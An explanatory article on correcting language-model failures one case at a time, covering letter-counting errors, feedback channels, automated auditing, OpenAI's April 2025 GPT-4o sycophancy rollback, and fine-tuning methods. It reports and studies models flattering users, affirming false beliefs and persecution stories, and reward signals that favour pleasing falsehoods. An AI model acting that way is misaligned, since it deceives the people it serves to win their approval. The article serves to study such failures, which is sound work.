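# Correcting language-model failures one case at a time, and the errors that remain

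## What a language-model failure is, and what it means to fix one

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that continues or answers it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and many coding and search tools run on these models. The models sometimes give answers that are wrong, or accurate but unwanted, such as instructions for a crime. Developers who learn of a bad answer usually try to stop the model from giving it again. They can train the model further on a better answer, change some of its internal numbers directly, add a written instruction, or add a check to the software around it. A *fix* here means any of these changes.

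### Tokens, weights and training

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" in plain lower case into "str", "aw" and "berry", and in capitals into "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY". Sixteen ways of writing the word, with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, use 22 different tokens between them. The model receives the tokens' numbers instead of their letters, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's.

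The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. It does this through layers of multiplication and addition, using billions of stored numbers called *weights* or parameters. The surrounding software picks one of the probable tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. Starting from random weights, the training software runs the model on a stretch of existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for an open family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, pretraining and two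 shorter stages that extend it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors, and all later training took about nine more days. The paper estimates the cost at $2.75 million. A developer is therefore unlikely to start again from random weights to correct one wrong answer.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not yet answer questions well. *Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token.

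Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements of answers instead of example answers to imitate. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score, called the *reward signal*. The language model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward signal can also come from software that checks answers. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 directly on pairs of better and worse answers, then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics and code, where software can check the result.

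### No faulty line to change

A bug in ordinary software is in a specific part of the code. Suppose a program miscounts the letters in a word because a loop stops one character too early. A programmer can correct that line, and the program then counts correctly for every word. Another programmer can read the change and see which inputs it affects.

A language model's wrong answer can't be traced to a faulty line of code, because the same billions of weights help produce every answer. Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student working on this problem, explained in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023) that developers do not know which weights need to change. Training on a corrected answer means calculating a small adjustment to all of them, and the difficulty is deciding how much of it to apply. His example was teaching a model that Rishi Sunak had become Britain's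 prime minister. The model names Sunak only in reply to one particular wording if the change is too small, but also names him when asked for the prime minister of India if it is too large. The second error is a *side effect*, a change in behaviour on inputs that the fix was not meant to affect.

The developer therefore has to test, and no test can cover everything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 10⁵, the number of possible sequences of 20 tokens is

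(10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

The round vocabulary figure is realistic, since *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives 100,278 tokens for a small model of the OLMo 2 family. A machine that had checked a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁶ by now.

Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that nobody will ever type. But even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ sequences, and the same machine would need about 3,000 years. Twenty tokens are only about fifteen English words, and Olmo 3 accepts inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. For most questions, someone would also have to work out the right answer.

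### One miscounted letter

Letter counts are a convenient illustration because the right answer is never in doubt. The best-known case is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", which is three. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* collects press reports from late August 2024 and a dialogue in which ChatGPT answered "two" and repeated it after the user had spelled the word out. In December 2024, most models still answered two, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, gave three after around 22 seconds. GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, also answered three if the user first had it list the letters and then asked for the count.

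Many newer models answer the famous question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues report that recent models still get small variants of it wrong.

A *failure case* is one input on which the model went wrong, such as the exact question about "strawberry". A *failure mode* is a group of failure cases with a common cause, which one fix could in principle remove together. Anyone can confirm the strawberry case by asking the question, but identifying its failure mode requires a hypothesis about the cause. The mode might include only questions about the letter r, or all letter counting, or every task that depends on something smaller than a token, such as reversing a word or reading a map drawn in typed characters. A developer who trains the model to answer "three" has fixed one case. How many other cases the training fixes depends on which of these groups actually share a cause.

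In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) had eight models count every letter in 10,000 random words. The prompt included a worked example, "strawberry" with its three r's. GPT-4o, the best of the eight, still miscounted at least one letter in 17% of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half. Having the right count for one word in the prompt did not make the models reliable on the others. The errors clustered on letters that occur more than once in a word, whichever letters they were, so a failure mode as narrow as miscounting the letter r looks unlikely.

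The cause of the miscounts is less clear. Fu and colleagues compared letters that occur twice inside one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens, found similar error rates, and concluded that the problem is counting, not tokenization. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) blame both tokenization and the training text, in which people almost never write down which letters a word contains because any reader can see them. In small models they trained on artificial tasks, the ability to work with characters appeared suddenly and late.

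Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, give a third account. They studied models of 2 to 9 billion weights whose answers were close to guessing among one, two and three. Simple classifiers could often recover the right count from the models' intermediate numbers, but the last layers lowered that count's probability. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, urge some caution about this kind of evidence. A classifier can partly guess a count from the word's length, and Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. Acharya and colleagues found spelling information, such as a word's last letter, stored with the word in sixteen models, but they leave open how a model uses it to answer a question.

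Each of these explanations could be partly right, and they imply different fixes: more text about spelling, practice in counting, or a change to the last layers.

Grouping all errors below the level of tokens into one failure mode, the broadest candidate, fits the evidence badly. In *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), GPT-4o was right 89% of the time when counting a given letter, 66% when counting the distinct letters in a word, and 63% to 65% when locating a letter. The way the tokenizer split a word had little relation to accuracy at counting but mattered more for locating a letter, where accuracy fell as the token containing the letter grew longer. Newer models show wider gaps. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 32 billion weights. The best of them, GPT-OSS-20B, was right 89% of the time when counting the single-character edits that separate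 two strings, but 6.75% of the time when copying out the characters between two numbered positions in a long text.

One weakness could hurt harder tasks more, so unequal scores do not prove separate causes. A better test is to fix a supposed cause and see whether the errors stop. Rabe and colleagues did this by training a model of about 0.9 billion weights with each token's spelling built into its numerical representation. Correct letter counts rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and correct answers about which letter stands at a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Accuracy at reversing words stayed at zero because the model kept writing them forwards. So missing spelling information is one cause of miscounting, at least in a model this small, but most of the miscounts remained after spelling was added, and reversing words requires something besides spelling information.

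### The residual error rate

Whatever the fixes achieve, some inputs will still fail. The *residual error rate* is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated kind of use, that still fail after the fixes. Write D(x) for the probability that this use produces the input x, and f(x) for a marker that is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

residual error rate = Σ D(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x.

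The residual error rate depends on both f, which the model determines, and D, which the people using the model determine. One model therefore has a separate residual error rate for each use.

The choice of inputs can greatly change the measured error rate, even within one simple task. Larni and colleagues asked models to count the characters in English words. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, accuracy was 97.7% on single-token words and 46.2% on words of six tokens or more. The error rate would therefore be near 2% or above 50%, depending on which of these groups a test used.

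Ordinary use may contain very few of the inputs in question. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, remark that people rarely need a chatbot to count letters, though they argue that related weaknesses matter in practical work with tables and typed maps. Take a model that gets one letter count in ten wrong, roughly GPT-4o's rate in the CharBench test, and suppose that one question in 100,000 to a general chatbot asks for a letter count. Those failures then add one in a million to the chatbot's residual error rate. Put the same model into a word-puzzle app where half the questions ask for letter counts, and they add one in twenty. Now let a tester hunt for words that the model miscounts and keep only those. Nearly every input in the tester's collection fails, although nobody has touched the weights. (The shares of questions are invented; only the one-in-ten figure has a measurement behind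 it.)

A claim that a model "rarely fails" therefore means little unless we know what the model is used for. The same is true of a claim that fixes are working, since a fix can lower the failure rate for puzzle players but barely change it for users of a general chatbot.

How much case-by-case repair can achieve depends on two things. The first is how many other answers change when a developer corrects one, such as the answer about "strawberry", and how many of those change for the worse. The second is whether many fixes add up to a low error rate for a given use, or whether new failures appear about as fast as developers remove old ones, a pattern critics call "whack-a-mole".

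## How developers learn of failures

A developer can correct a failure only after a person or program has detected it. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that "strawberry" contains two r's. The user may press a thumbs-down button, write to the company, or copy the answer into a worksheet without noticing the error. If the user doesn't notice, the developer learns of the error only if staff or hired testers encounter the same mistake, an automated search triggers it, or an analyst finds it in a sample of real conversations. These channels catch different errors and differ in who decides that an answer was wrong.

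### Ratings and complaints

A thumbs-down records only the user's judgment of an answer, usually without a reason, and few people press the button. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. The 372 programmers in their sample sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%, counting both thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

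Follow-up messages contain more feedback than the buttons do, since a user who writes "this doesn't work" has also judged the previous answer. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up. It marked about 7% of all messages as negative and 1% as positive, more than 13 times the number of button ratings. Its labels agreed with human readers in 75% of the cases they checked. Such detectors still miss much of the feedback. The better of two compared in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found 69% of it in one test set and 36% in another. All these methods measure the user's opinion, and Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

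Developers can also train on these reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how to use a heart emoji under an answer as a yes-or-no training signal. Any bias in what users like then affects the model as well as the developer's list of failures.

Written complaints give more detail, but a developer has to recognise a pattern in them. In early August 2025, users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a software fault had been sending 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers since 5 August. The company could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent. Two further faults then produced different symptoms for different users. Anthropic's own tests did not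 show the decline that users described, and its privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The company began deploying a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, thirty days after that fault appeared. Users could not have known from a bad answer that none of the three faults was in the model's weights.

### The reporting filter

The number of reports depends on how often an error occurs, how many users notice it, and how many of those bother to report it:

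expected reports = occurrences × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported.

If users notice half of a certain kind of error and report 1% of those, 200 occurrences yield

200 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 1 report.

That is an average. If each occurrence has the same independent chance of leading to a report, there is a 37% chance that 200 occurrences lead to none. The 1% is an assumption. The 0.6% at Google is a share of all answers, good and bad, so it doesn't measure the share of noticed errors that people report, though it suggests that 1% is not absurdly low.

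The shares also vary from one kind of error to another. The following figures are invented.

| Kind of error | Occurrences | Noticed | Reported if noticed | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 9 |
| A believable but false date | 10,000 | 2% | 1% | 2 |

A developer who fixed the most-reported failures first would start with the faulty code, even though the false dates are ten times as common.

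Developers are least likely to learn of errors that please or persuade the user, because these can earn praise. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than the rest. Most of the users who had visibly acted on a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. The researchers measured the potential for harm more often than harm itself, and they acknowledge that some people may want to defer to the model. Still, a developer who looked for failures among the thumbs-down ratings would tend to miss these conversations.

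### Staff and outside testers

Testers can try a model before users have it. Staff who know how the company wants the model to behave talk to it at length and note what seems wrong, including faults that nobody has written a test for. They judge by experience and taste, and they see far fewer conversations than the public does. Companies also hire outside testers, known as red teamers, to provoke harmful answers. What red teamers find depends partly on which harms the company has asked them to look for.

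Testers can reveal more than wrong answers. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes outside testers who tried a new, more human-sounding voice for ChatGPT in 2024. They thanked the chatbot more often than before and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended, which a list of failed prompts would not have recorded.

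Staff may also be using a slightly different product from the public. In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, one of which introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning. Neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems at first, partly because an internal experiment and an unrelated display change made the bug hard to trigger. Another change, an instruction to write shorter answers, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Only a wider set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible.

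### Automated search with ProbeLLM

In automated auditing, a second language model does the tester's work. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) describes one such system. The search begins with questions from public tests that the examined model got wrong. Another language model, the generator, then writes new questions in two ways. In a local step, it changes a detail of an earlier question, so if the examined model miscounted the letters in "strawberry", the generator might ask about "raspberry". In a broad step, the software identifies the topics already covered and instructs the generator to choose a different one.

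To decide where to look next, the software keeps two counts for every question v: N(v), the number of new questions it has derived from v, and E(v), the number of those that the model failed. It chooses the question with the highest value of

E(v)/N(v) + β · √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where u is the question from which v itself came and β is a setting. The first term favours questions whose variants often cause failures, and the second favours questions that the search has hardly tried. Suppose that β is 1 and N(u) is 14. A question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.60 + 0.51 = 1.11. One with a single failure in 2 attempts scores 0.50 + 1.15 = 1.65, so the search goes there next.

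The generator also writes a reference answer to each question, running short programs for calculations and searching the web for facts. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in these experiments, compares the examined model's answer with the reference. Whether an answer is marked wrong therefore depends on two language models and their tools.

The system then groups the failure cases into candidate failure modes. A language model first describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, because grouping by the text of the questions alone would sort the failures by topic. The system converts each question and its description together into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and looks for dense clusters. To name a cluster, a language model reads a few typical failures from its centre and a few from its edge, each edge case paired with the most similar question that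 the tested model answered correctly. The pairs help it describe where the weakness stops.

On average, writing, answering and judging a test took fewer than 6,000 tokens and cost less than ten cents. Examining one model took 500 tests, so it cost under $50 before the grouping. The cost is low because no person writes the questions or marks the answers, and because the search uses a fixed number of tests and concentrates them where it has already found failures.

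GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, failed 75% of its tests, and the failures formed 16 clusters. GPT-5.2 failed 29%, in five clusters. These percentages are not estimates of the residual error rate in ordinary use, because the search is designed to find hard questions.

Five annotators checked a sample of the tests. They agreed with the judge every time but confirmed only about 94% of the reference answers. If the other 6% were wrong, a model that answered those questions correctly would be marked as failing. GPT-5.2 failed 29 of every hundred tests, and as many as 6 of those failures could be correct answers. The failure rate also depends on which model writes the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the tests that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote and 56% of those from Llama 3.3, an older open model from Meta. Llama may have found more weaknesses or written more faulty questions.

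The clusters also leave out many cases, between 32% and 51% for the five models with published figures. Cases within a cluster resemble each other, but that is weaker evidence of a common cause than a fix that removes them together. Huang and colleagues did train models on the failures they found. ProbeLLM also needs questions with a checkable answer. It works well for letter counts, but it has no reference answer for how warmly a chatbot should respond to a bad business plan.

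### Sampling real conversations

Developers can estimate how common a problem is by sampling real conversations, including those nobody complained about. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations with software that classifies and summarises them, so that researchers need not read them. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The software identifies failures using a definition that people wrote, and it makes mistakes. One classifier meant to find users who treated the model as their master also flagged users who had ordered the model to call them "Master".

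Analysts who sample conversations find only the problems they look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that until 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or mental distress. After August 2025, the company examined a sample for such signs and found possible indications of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people.

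### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI received conflicting evidence from several of these channels about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the update's release, explains how the company built such updates. Teams tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in one model. They fine-tuned a pretrained model and then used reinforcement learning with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for behaviour, and whether users liked the answers.

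The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests using fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old version. The small group seemed to like the update and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, was more likely to come back daily.

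Neither result was strong evidence against *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. No offline test required for release measured it. The A/B tests relied on users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to flatter would be expected to do well in them.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. By the company's account, they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that three employees told them the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Either way, OpenAI relied on favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

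The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". The model also encouraged doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, which OpenAI considered a safety concern. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

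That version, released in late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because reverting to an even earlier one would have lost gains in science, mathematics and coding. The rollback therefore undid the April update but left the earlier sycophancy in place.

OpenAI could establish from its own records what the update contained, which tests it had run, what the testers had said, and that no release test covered sycophancy. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. In what it called an "early assessment", the company wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have shifted the model towards sycophancy. It believed that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases,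 but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report as a finding that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. A direct test would be to train the same update again without the ratings and compare the two models, but neither OpenAI statement describes one.

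The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to run an early trial for volunteers and to give hands-on testing more weight. Anthropic had had a sycophancy test since 2022.

### When the feedback is biased

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how biased ratings can make a model more sycophantic. Let p be the probability, before reinforcement learning, that the model agrees with a false belief stated in a prompt. Suppose for simplicity that every agreeing answer earns a reward d points higher than every correction. Ideal training of strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement, p/(1 − p), by e^(βd). If p is 20%, agreement rises to about 40% when βd is 1 and to 65% when βd is 2. If the model almost never agreed before training,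 its behaviour changes very little. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common and shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration tested. These results make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they don't establish how much the ratings contributed in April 2025.

Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. If 60% of users prefer a flattering falsehood to a correction, a hundred ratings might by luck favour the correction, but a million will almost certainly favour the falsehood. A reward model trained on those ratings will learn the same preference. Sharma and colleagues found that even a reward model trained specifically for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave higher scores to the answers with more potential to distort a user's judgement.

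A feedback loop can therefore correct errors that users notice and dislike, such as code that crashes or flattery so crude that people post it as a joke, but not errors that users mostly like, because they rate those answers highly. Someone who judges the answers on other grounds has to correct those. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, and a sycophancy test fixes in advance which user beliefs are false, but both methods require a developer to suspect the problem already.

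Corrections also depend on the developer accepting lower approval from users. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and many users complained that they had lost a companion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users and in October promised a version with more of the personality they had liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff that month that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

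## Training a model on corrected answers

When a developer decides that an answer is wrong, the most direct fix is to train the model further on a better one. Before training, the developer has to decide what the model should learn from the failure, and afterwards has to find out what it actually learned.

### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a user reports that a chatbot found two r's in "strawberry". The developer first tries to reproduce the failure. The software picks among the probable tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and the developer needs to ask it many times. If the model answers "three" in 20 of 100 attempts, the right answer has a probability of about 0.2, which the developer can try to raise. If the failure never recurs, its cause may lie outside the weights, as it did when Anthropic's servers misdirected requests in August 2025.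 In that case, training on letter counts would not help. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) did this step on a larger scale in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. They had a model with 6.1 billion weights attempt 974 beginners' programming tasks 30 times each, and asked for corrections only on the 321 tasks that it never solved.

Someone then writes the right answer. For a letter count this takes seconds. Chen and colleagues paid annotators $23 to explain and repair each faulty program, which took 27 minutes on average. The answer's form matters as well as its content, because the model learns to predict every token. If the developer spells out the word letter by letter before giving the count, the model may learn to spell before it counts, whereas an answer of just "three" gives it no steps to imitate.

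A model can learn very little from one question about "strawberry", so the developer, or another language model, writes variants with other words, letters and phrasings. "Raspberry" is a poor choice because it also has three r's, and a model that had only learned to answer "three" to every counting question would get it right. That model would get "cherry" wrong, since it has two r's. The developer sets some variants aside for a *held-out test*, which uses different cases from the fix and draws them from a different source. If one template produces both the training questions and the test questions, a model that has learned only the template can pass.

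The developer then mixes the training variants with ordinary data: questions of many kinds that already have good answers. Training on letter counts alone would improve letter counting even if it damaged the model's other abilities. Including ordinary questions helps prevent changes that would worsen the model's answers to them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and the developer can save several versions along the way in case the last one is not the best.

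Finally, the developer runs the held-out test and checks a large collection of unrelated questions for *regressions*, which are inputs that the model answered well before the update and badly after it. The developer has to compare the old and new versions question by question because average scores can hide regressions. If 50 of 1,000 answers go from wrong to right and 50 others go from right to wrong, the average stays the same.

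### The loss on a right answer

In supervised fine-tuning, the training software expresses how far the model is from the right answer as a number, the *loss*, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. For one prompt,

loss = −log p(correct answer | prompt),

where p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after that prompt, and log is the natural logarithm. If "three" has a probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.11. For an answer of several tokens, the software adds up the losses of the tokens.

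The loss on this prompt depends on that one probability and nothing else. Several quite different rules could produce it.

| Rule the model might follow | r's in "strawberry" | s's in "strawberry" | r's in "cherry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "three" to this exact question | 3 | as before | as before |
| Answer "three" to any question about "strawberry" | 3 | 3 | as before |
| Answer "three" to any letter count | 3 | 3 | 3 |
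| Count the letter | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If each rule gave "three" a probability of 0.9 on the first question, the loss would be 0.11 in all four rows, even though only the last rule answers the other two questions correctly. Training adjusts billions of weights to lower the loss, and many combinations of weights lower it equally well. Which combination training reaches depends on the starting weights, the size of the adjustments and the other training data.

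Adding the other two questions to the training set would help. A model that answers "three" to every letter count gives "one" and "two" low probabilities, so its total loss stays high until training moves it away from that rule. But the model could still memorise all three answers. However many variants the developer adds, some rules will fit all of them and fail elsewhere, so the developer still needs the held-out test even when the training loss is low.

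### Preferred and rejected answers

The supervised loss uses only the good answer. A developer who has kept the bad one as well can train on the pair. The older way of doing this was to train a reward model on many such pairs and then use reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model by calculating a reward from the language model's own probabilities. For an answer y to a prompt x, the implied reward is

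r(y) = β · [log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)],

where p is the model in training, p₀ is a copy of it from before the training, and β is a setting. An answer has a positive reward if it has become more probable since the start. With w for the preferred answer and l for the rejected one,

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the rewards into the probability that a judge with those rewards would choose w. At the start, both rewards are zero, so that probability is 0.5 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693.

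In an example with β set to 0.1, two fairly long answers each start with a very small probability. Training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 nats, which makes it about 7 times as probable, and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3 nats, which divides its probability by about 20. The rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, a difference of 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has fallen to 0.474. The size of the next adjustment depends on the judge's probability of choosing wrongly, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.378, so training puts less weight on pairs that the model already orders well.

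Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can fall while the corrected answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the corrected answer drops by 1 nat and that of the rejected answer by 6, the difference is again 5 nats and the loss is again 0.474, but the corrected answer is now 37% as probable as before. This is called likelihood displacement, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) demonstrates it even in training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The lost probability goes to other answers, which is harmless if they mean the same as the corrected one, but in some of the experiments it went to answers that meant the opposite.

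*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the preferred and rejected answers in a test set both became much less probable after this kind of training, and that the similarity between the two answers is an important factor. Training on corrections is especially prone to this problem because a corrected answer usually resembles the original. For example, "There are two r's" and "There are three r's" differ by one word.

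### Rewards for the model's own answers

Supervised and preference training use texts that exist before the run begins. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers that the model writes during the run, so nobody has to supply the right answer in advance if a program, a reward model or another judge can recognise it.

In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The software scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable,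 usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens about 17% of the time when the model is right in one attempt out of five, and 92% of the time when it is right in one out of a hundred. Supervised training avoids this problem because the developer supplies an answer that the model would rarely write on its own.

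A reward also has a much wider effect than a single corrected answer, because it influences every answer it scores. Developers often add several rewards together, and changing the weight of one can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest correction scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for user approval, while a flattering falsehood scores 0 and 0.9. With equal weights, the correction scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.9, but if approval counts double, the falsehood does, at 1.8 to 1.4. OpenAI described a shift of this kind in its account of the April 2025 update, although it had not set out to reward flattery.

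### Ratings, rewrites, comments and marked passages

Training can only use the information in the correction. A developer learns from a rating that something about an answer was good or bad. A choice between two answers adds little, because the better of two long answers may still have faults. A rewrite supplies the text the model should have produced, but leaves unclear which changes mattered. A comment describes the fault, but a person or model still has to rewrite the answer. An annotator can also mark each faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it.

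Chen and colleagues tested comments in words on models that are now several generations old. In their example, a program should have added up every second number in a list but added up all of them. The annotator's comment pointed this out and suggested picking out every second number first. The procedure, imitation learning from language feedback, turned such comments into training data:

1. The model wrote programs, and the researchers kept ones that failed their tests.
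2. Annotators explained in words what was wrong and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model, which had learned from 44 examples how to apply such comments, rewrote programs for 128 other tasks. It produced at least one working version for 61% of them, or 78 tasks.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on those 78 working programs.

The comments improved the repairs. Before the second copy had any special training, ten attempts with the right comment produced a working program for 13.8% of tasks, compared with 4.0% when the researchers shuffled the comments among the programs.

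The model fine-tuned on model-written repairs then attempted 100 other tasks. A single attempt passed the tests 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model. Fine-tuning on the annotators' rewrites gave 33%, and fine-tuning on the tasks' reference solutions gave 22%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reference solutions were harder to learn from because the model assigned very low probability to more of them, whereas a rewrite of the model's own program stays close to what it already produces. With 100 test tasks, the gap between 36% and 33% is too small to show that model-written repairs are better than human ones. But the results suggest that annotators could leave the rewriting to a model, at least when software can check the rewrites.

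*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent experiment in which four annotators marked passages in a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, had written these long answers to demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, encyclopedia pages and research papers. The annotators read the answers in pairs, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy" or a factual error, and chose the better answer. The final collection had 277 annotated answers with 1,303 disliked passages, an average of 4.7 per answer.

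The same Llama model then rewrote each answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. An answer with four disliked passages therefore produced five versions, each preferable to the one before, and four training pairs. The researchers trained Llama on different selections from this material and had people compare the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts. The scores below use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

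| Training material | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Final rewrites only, supervised | 1377 |
| Choices between two original answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step in the chain | 1634 |

The last model led the one trained on plain choices by 169 points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points, but the gap was even larger when an automatic judge made many more comparisons. Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark up a pair of answers and choose between them, only 36 seconds more than for the choice alone, presumably because they had to read both answers closely anyway.

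Training on every step did not beat simply pairing the original with the final rewrite by a statistically significant margin, so most of the benefit seems to come from pairing the original with a good rewrite. Training the model to imitate the rewrites alone had no measurable effect, while including the faulty original as the rejected answer made a large difference.

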